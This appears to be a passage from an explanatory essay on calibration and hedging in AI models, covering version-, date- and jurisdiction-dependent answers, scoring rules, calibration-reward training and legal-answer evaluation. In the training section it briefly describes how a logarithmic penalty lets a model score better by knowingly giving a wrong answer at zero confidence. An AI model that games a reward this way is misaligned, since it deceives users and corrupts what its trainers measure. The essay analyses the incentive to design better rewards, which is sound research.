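The cutoff disclaimer is the weakest of the five. An assistant can attach it to every answer, so it doesn't show the user which answers need checking. It also points to the wrong period. The pandas developers removed `append` long before June 2026, but a reader could easily take the disclaimer to mean that only changes after that month are a concern. A cutoff is worth mentioning when the question is about something recent, such as the latest release of a library.

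Naming the version works well when there are only two or three cases to cover. One sentence is enough for `append`, but an assistant can't list the Medicaid limits of 51 jurisdictions when the user doesn't name a state. It has to ask, or answer for one place and name it, as in "In Alaska in July 2025, the limit was 225%." For this kind of hedge, the model also has to know where the answer changes. A model that wrongly says `append` was removed in version 3.0 would mislead users of 2.0 with a precise and convincing hedge.

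Asking the user a question is worth the delay only if the reply could change the assistant's answer. If the user wants to add a row to a pandas DataFrame, `concat` works in both 1.5 and 2.0, so the assistant has no reason to ask which version they have. In other cases, it can't usefully answer the main question without asking. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on evaluating legal AI, gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating and who wants to know the deadline for a claim. The deadline depends on where the tenant lives and when they gave notice. An assistant can still explain the usual steps for requesting a repair while it asks for both.

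Whether a lookup is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the answer and how costly a mistake would be. Count a right answer as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of L, and the lookup itself as a cost of c. If p is the chance of being right from memory and r the chance of being right after the lookup, then:

```
value from memory   = p − (1 − p) × L
value after lookup  = r − (1 − r) × L − c

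look it up if (r − p) × (1 + L) > c
```

Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time without a lookup (p = 0.60) and 95% of the time with one (r = 0.95), and a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good (L = 3). A lookup is then worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 1.4 right answers. For a function that has never changed, with p = 0.95 and r = 0.97, that limit falls to 0.08. Reading the version number of an installed library takes one line of code, so it is nearly always worthwhile. A web search may not be, because it can make the assistant less accurate. GPT-4o solved fewer than half as many GitChameleon problems with a search engine as without one.

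Abstaining avoids wrong answers but also withholds correct ones. On revised medical guidelines, GPT-4o said "I don't know" so often that it left out many correct current rules along with the old ones. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that an assistant decline only the conclusion it can't support and answer the rest.

### Why one confidence figure is not enough

A model can be sure of a fact and unsure whether it applies. Suppose it is 95% sure that a function parameter exists in some version of a library, but only 60% sure that the parameter exists in the version the user named. The second figure is the first multiplied by the chance that the parameter fits the user's version, given that it exists at all:

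```
0.95 × 0.63 ≈ 0.60
```

If the assistant reports only "95% sure", it answers a question that the user didn't ask.

The *Brier score* measures how much this costs. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the model is right about the user's version 60% of the time, the expected scores are:

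```
reporting 0.95:  0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36
reporting 0.60:  0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.24
```

Stating a probability of 0.60 gives the best expected score. Overstating the probability by 0.35 worsens the expected score by 0.35², or about 0.12.

Reporting 0.60 alone is honest but still leaves something out. A programmer who hears "60% sure" doesn't know whether the parameter may be an invention or may belong to another release. In the first case, the programmer should look for a different approach, and in the second, a glance at the manual for the right version is enough. Two models with the same overall confidence can therefore call for different hedges:

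| Sure that it exists somewhere | Sure that it fits the version, if it exists | Overall | Useful hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 60% | "This parameter exists, but check that 2.1 has it." |
| 63% | 95% | 60% | "I may be misremembering this parameter." |

Existing measurements don't separate these two parts of a model's doubt about a single answer. The drift probe estimates whether a fact has changed since the cutoff, and FinDendro records whether a model claims to know a value.

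### A price for wrong answers

Most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model can raise its expected score by answering even when it has almost no idea. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models present guesses as facts. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

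They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring replies as follows:

```
right answer     +1
"I don't know"    0
wrong answer     −t / (1 − t)
```

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

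Applied to the parameter above, the rule shows what happens when a model consults the wrong confidence figure:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if right 60% of the time | Expected score if right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model would gain an average of 0.80 points by answering if its 95% figure were correct, but it actually loses an average of 0.60 points.

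This form of the rule covers only full answers and refusals. But the model in the example could also output a hedged answer, that the parameter exists in some versions and the user should check 2.1. That narrower claim is right 95% of the time, and an evaluator could give it partial credit. Suppose a correct hedged answer earns 0.4 points and an incorrect one loses the usual 3. The hedge has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.23, which is higher than that of either the plain answer or "I don't know".

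The size of the partial credit determines when a model should stop hedging. With these numbers, a plain answer scores higher once the model is more than about 81% sure that the parameter fits the stated version. If a hedged answer scored almost as high as a correct plain answer, the model would do best to hedge nearly everything.

A single threshold can't suit every subject either. Wrong pandas code usually stops with an error that the programmer sees at once, whereas Taranukhin and Shwartz class deadlines, eligibility, loss of housing and immigration status as high-risk because the harm may be hard to undo. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so it can vary by subject, and a tester can run the same questions at several thresholds. If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, it should withhold more answers as the threshold rises, starting with those it is most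 likely to get wrong.

### Training with calibration rewards

Reinforcement learning usually has the same flaw as the benchmarks, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

```
reward if right = 1 − (1 − q)²
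reward if wrong = 0 − q²
```

A model that is right with probability p gets the highest expected reward, p², by reporting q = p. Because p² rises with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the parameter example, reporting 0.60 gives an expected reward of 0.36, and reporting 0.95 gives 0.24.

A logarithmic penalty can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. This penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Under it, a model that is 30% sure would expect a reward of about −0.31 for an honest reply, but it could score 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The Brier penalty doesn't create this incentive, since an honest reply never has a negative expected reward.

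The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
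|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 |

A model with 63% accuracy that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error of 0.37. The penalty removed almost all of this error with little loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on other kinds of questions, but the remaining error was considerably larger, so a model trained on trivia may be less well calibrated on tax law.

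*TruthRL* (2025), by Wei, Yang and colleagues, uses a simpler reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. Training with this reward reduced false answers by 28.9% across four benchmarks compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses trivia questions and a logarithmic scoring rule to train models to state their confidence.

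None of these experiments trained a model on questions whose correct answers differ by software version or jurisdiction. They covered dates slightly better, since one of TruthRL's four benchmarks, CRAG, includes questions whose answers change over periods from seconds to years. But the headline result averages over all questions, so it doesn't show how well the model did on those. Other experiments did train models on software versions, but they left out confidence. ReCode, for example, rewards a model for following a release note, regardless of how sure the model is.

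Ordinary calibration training may do little for version errors if few training questions depend on the version. Suppose 90 of 100 questions concern stable facts, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and the other 10 depend on a version, with 60% accuracy. A model that reports 91.5% for all of them is perfectly calibrated overall, although it overstates its confidence on the version questions by more than 30 points:

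| Share of questions that depend on a version | Brier score with one average confidence | Brier score with the right confidence for each group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.174 | 0.144 | 0.031 |

So small a gain in reward does little to teach the model the distinction. Making half the questions version questions nearly triples the gain.

Each training question needs to state its condition, such as the software version, and the grader has to check the answer against that condition. If the grader accepts `append` as correct because it worked in some version of pandas, the reward will teach the model to report 95% confidence when it should report 60%.

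A model trained to express doubt could lose the habit if developers later train it on human ratings of which replies people prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined ratings used for this kind of training and found that raters tended to mark down text that expressed uncertainty.

### Scoring the claim and the response separately

Legal questions show why an evaluation needs more than one score. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should test each important claim for *legal warrant*. A claim has warrant when its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's place and situation, is in force on the relevant date, and has the legal status the assistant claims for it.

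In the paper's main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An assistant says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals, but the reply is wrong because the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same reply would be correct for someone who had lost to a private company. Checking that the cited rule exists, or that it is on the right topic, would not distinguish the two cases.

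Taranukhin and Shwartz score what the assistant does separately from whether its claims have support. They distinguish six acts, which a reply can combine:

- **answer** the question as asked
- **narrow** the answer to the part that the sources support
- **ask** for a missing fact
- **warn** about a likely and harmful mistake
- **abstain** from an unsupported conclusion
- **correct** a false premise

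To try out the labels, they wrote three replies to each of six questions. One reply gave the default rule, one was a broad refusal, and one narrowed the answer. Counting up their published labels gives these results:

| Reply | Claims have warrant | Response is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Broad refusal | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed answer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The refusals contain nothing false, so they would get as high a score as the narrowed answers if the score covered only supported claims. The researchers wrote the replies to illustrate these categories, so the pilot shows that the two scores can differ but not how often they do in real assistants.

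Their response score is the F1 between the acts in a reply and the acts that experts consider right, except that a reply scores zero if it presents an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled on a high-risk question. This works well against overconfidence but less well against over-hedging. Suppose the right acts are to answer, narrow and warn. A reply that performs all six possible acts includes the right three, so it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a respectable F1 of 0.67. On a question that needs only a plain answer, the same reply would get 0.29. An evaluation therefore needs plenty of questions that call for no hedge.

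They also weight errors by the harm they could do. If a reply contains one wrong deadline with a weight of 5 and three correct background statements with a weight of 1 each, 25% of its claims are wrong, but its weighted error is 5/8, or 63%. These weights are only illustrative. Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to set their weights in advance and test how much the results depend on them.

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that experts would need 125 to 250 hours to label 250 questions. Language models could propose labels more cheaply, but Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges share some of the faults being tested, so experts should confirm the high-risk labels.

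### An evaluation for versions, dates and places

A test of hedging can build on these ideas by asking about the same fact under several conditions. For `append`, a set of questions might look like this:

| Question | Correct answer | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does `append` work on DataFrames in pandas 1.5? | Yes | A plain yes, perhaps with the deprecation notice |
| Does it work in pandas 2.0? | No | A plain no, with the replacement |
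| Does it work in pandas? | It depends | Both cases, or a question about the version |
| Does `merge` work on DataFrames in pandas 2.0? | Yes, as in 1.5 | A plain yes with no hedge |

The first two questions are a pair that differ only in the version. As in LocalNewsQA, the model passes only if it gets both right, so a model that gives the same answer to both scores zero. A model that guesses yes or no at random passes a quarter of the pairs. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend similar pairs for law, in which the date, place or type of party changes. Yes/no questions suit these pairs, but a tester who also wants to trace errors should ask for names or numbers, as the yes/no version of the Medicaid questions showed.

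**A full history of valid answers.** For Medicaid, the count of wrong-state errors depended strongly on which records the tester checked. In *GT-FENG*, Feng found an even larger effect for French tax law. The data came from FiscalQA Pro, a benchmark that asks for amounts in the French tax code on particular dates. Feng rescored the published answers of 11 models against growing sets of records:

| Records checked | Wrong answers that match only another version, no documents | The same, with current law retrieved |
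|---|---|---|
| Correct amounts for the benchmark's other dates | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Also every amount in every other version of the article | 32.6% | 79.5% |
| Also the other amounts in the version that applied | 21.4% | 65.6% |

The full history indicates that models that received documents often confused versions of the law. The search system gave them only the current text, even for questions about the past, and 72.8% of the resulting wrong answers were amounts from that text. A tester with only the first set of records would conclude that the models almost never made this mistake.

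The last step lowers the shares because some answers also match another amount in the correct version, so the model may have used the right version but picked the wrong amount from it. Feng's method keeps every match and labels such answers ambiguous. It requires the tester to decide which records count as one source before seeing any answers, and to report the results for each set of records. The tester should also store a dated copy of every source, so that the old question remains a valid test of the earlier date after a rule changes.

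**Repeated answers.** Feng's main Medicaid analysis left out answers that changed on the second attempt. In a later check with seven open-weight models, he asked each question five times and used the most common answer. As he added records, the share of wrong answers that matched only other states fell from 56.0% to 35.9%. In the main analysis it fell from 57.7% to 35.5%, so this result didn't depend on the filter. A test of hedging should keep answers that disagree, though, because a model that answers yes three times and no twice should express doubt.

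**Separate scores for the answer and the hedge.** The answer score is the share of pairs that the model gets right. For hedges, a simple measure is:

```
separation = share of wrong answers with a hedge
             − share of right answers with a hedge
```

A model that hedges everything scores 0, as does one that never hedges. The measure needs a further check, as an invented example with 200 questions shows. Half of the questions depend on a version, and the model gets 60 of those 100 right. The others are controls about stable facts, and it gets 95 right. Four hedging habits then produce these results:

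| When the assistant hedges | Separation, all questions | Separation, version questions only | Controls hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Whenever the topic is one that changes | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| When it doubts its own answer | 0.54 | 0.45 | 7% |

The last two habits look equally good over all 200 questions. But on the version questions, an assistant that hedges by topic attaches the same warning to right and wrong answers. It has usefully learned which subjects are risky, but not which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Testers should therefore report both the separation for the version questions alone and the share of controls that the assistant hedged.

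Graders should also check whether the condition in a hedge matches the history of valid answers. For example, "before 3.0" would be wrong for `append`. They should also record whether the user could act on the hedge, and general advice to "consult the documentation" should not count.

Every set of questions should include some that don't specify a version, date or jurisdiction, to see whether the assistant asks, covers both cases or silently assumes one. An assistant with tools should be tested on the same questions in an environment where it can read the installed version. There it should usually check the version and then answer plainly, and a hedge should lower its score.

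Such a test needs more than 100 pairs. With 100, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to detect the gains of two or three points that country labels produced in training.

### Whether users act on hedges

An accurate hedge is of little use if people ignore it. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people heed hedges by asking 404 participants medical questions and giving some of the participants help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. The researchers traced the improvement to participants following fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

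Other experiments are less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic and estimation tasks and tested several interventions against overreliance, including a disclaimer. The interventions made people rely less on the model, but generally didn't make them better at judging when to rely on it. One would expect this from a warning that looks the same on right and wrong answers.

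*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of ordinary AI explanations and trusted longer ones more, even though they were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence made people better at judging which answers were right.

These studies suggest that hedges work when they vary with the model's actual uncertainty and make clear whose uncertainty it is. None of them tested a hedge that names a version, date or state. Such a hedge may work better than "I'm not sure" because it gives the reader something specific to compare with their own case, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing, because a phrase like "before pandas 2.0" sounds expert.

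The other objection is that a hedge leaves the user to do the checking. A programmer can check a version number in seconds, but someone facing eviction may be unable to check a court deadline at all. Telling that person to verify the local rules protects the developer more than the user. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 finding that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

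The objection is strongest when the assistant could have done the checking. A coding agent that writes "make sure your version supports this" when it could read the version itself saves one command but leaves the user to do the check. The objection is much weaker when only the user has the missing fact, such as the state they live in or the day they gave notice. Some rules fall between these cases because the assistant can't confirm them and the user can't easily look them up. The assistant should then hedge but also give the rule it found, the date and place that rule covers, and the office or web page where the user can confirm it. If one action is safe under every plausible rule, such as spending Missouri food benefits within nine months, the assistant can recommend it first and then explain the doubt.
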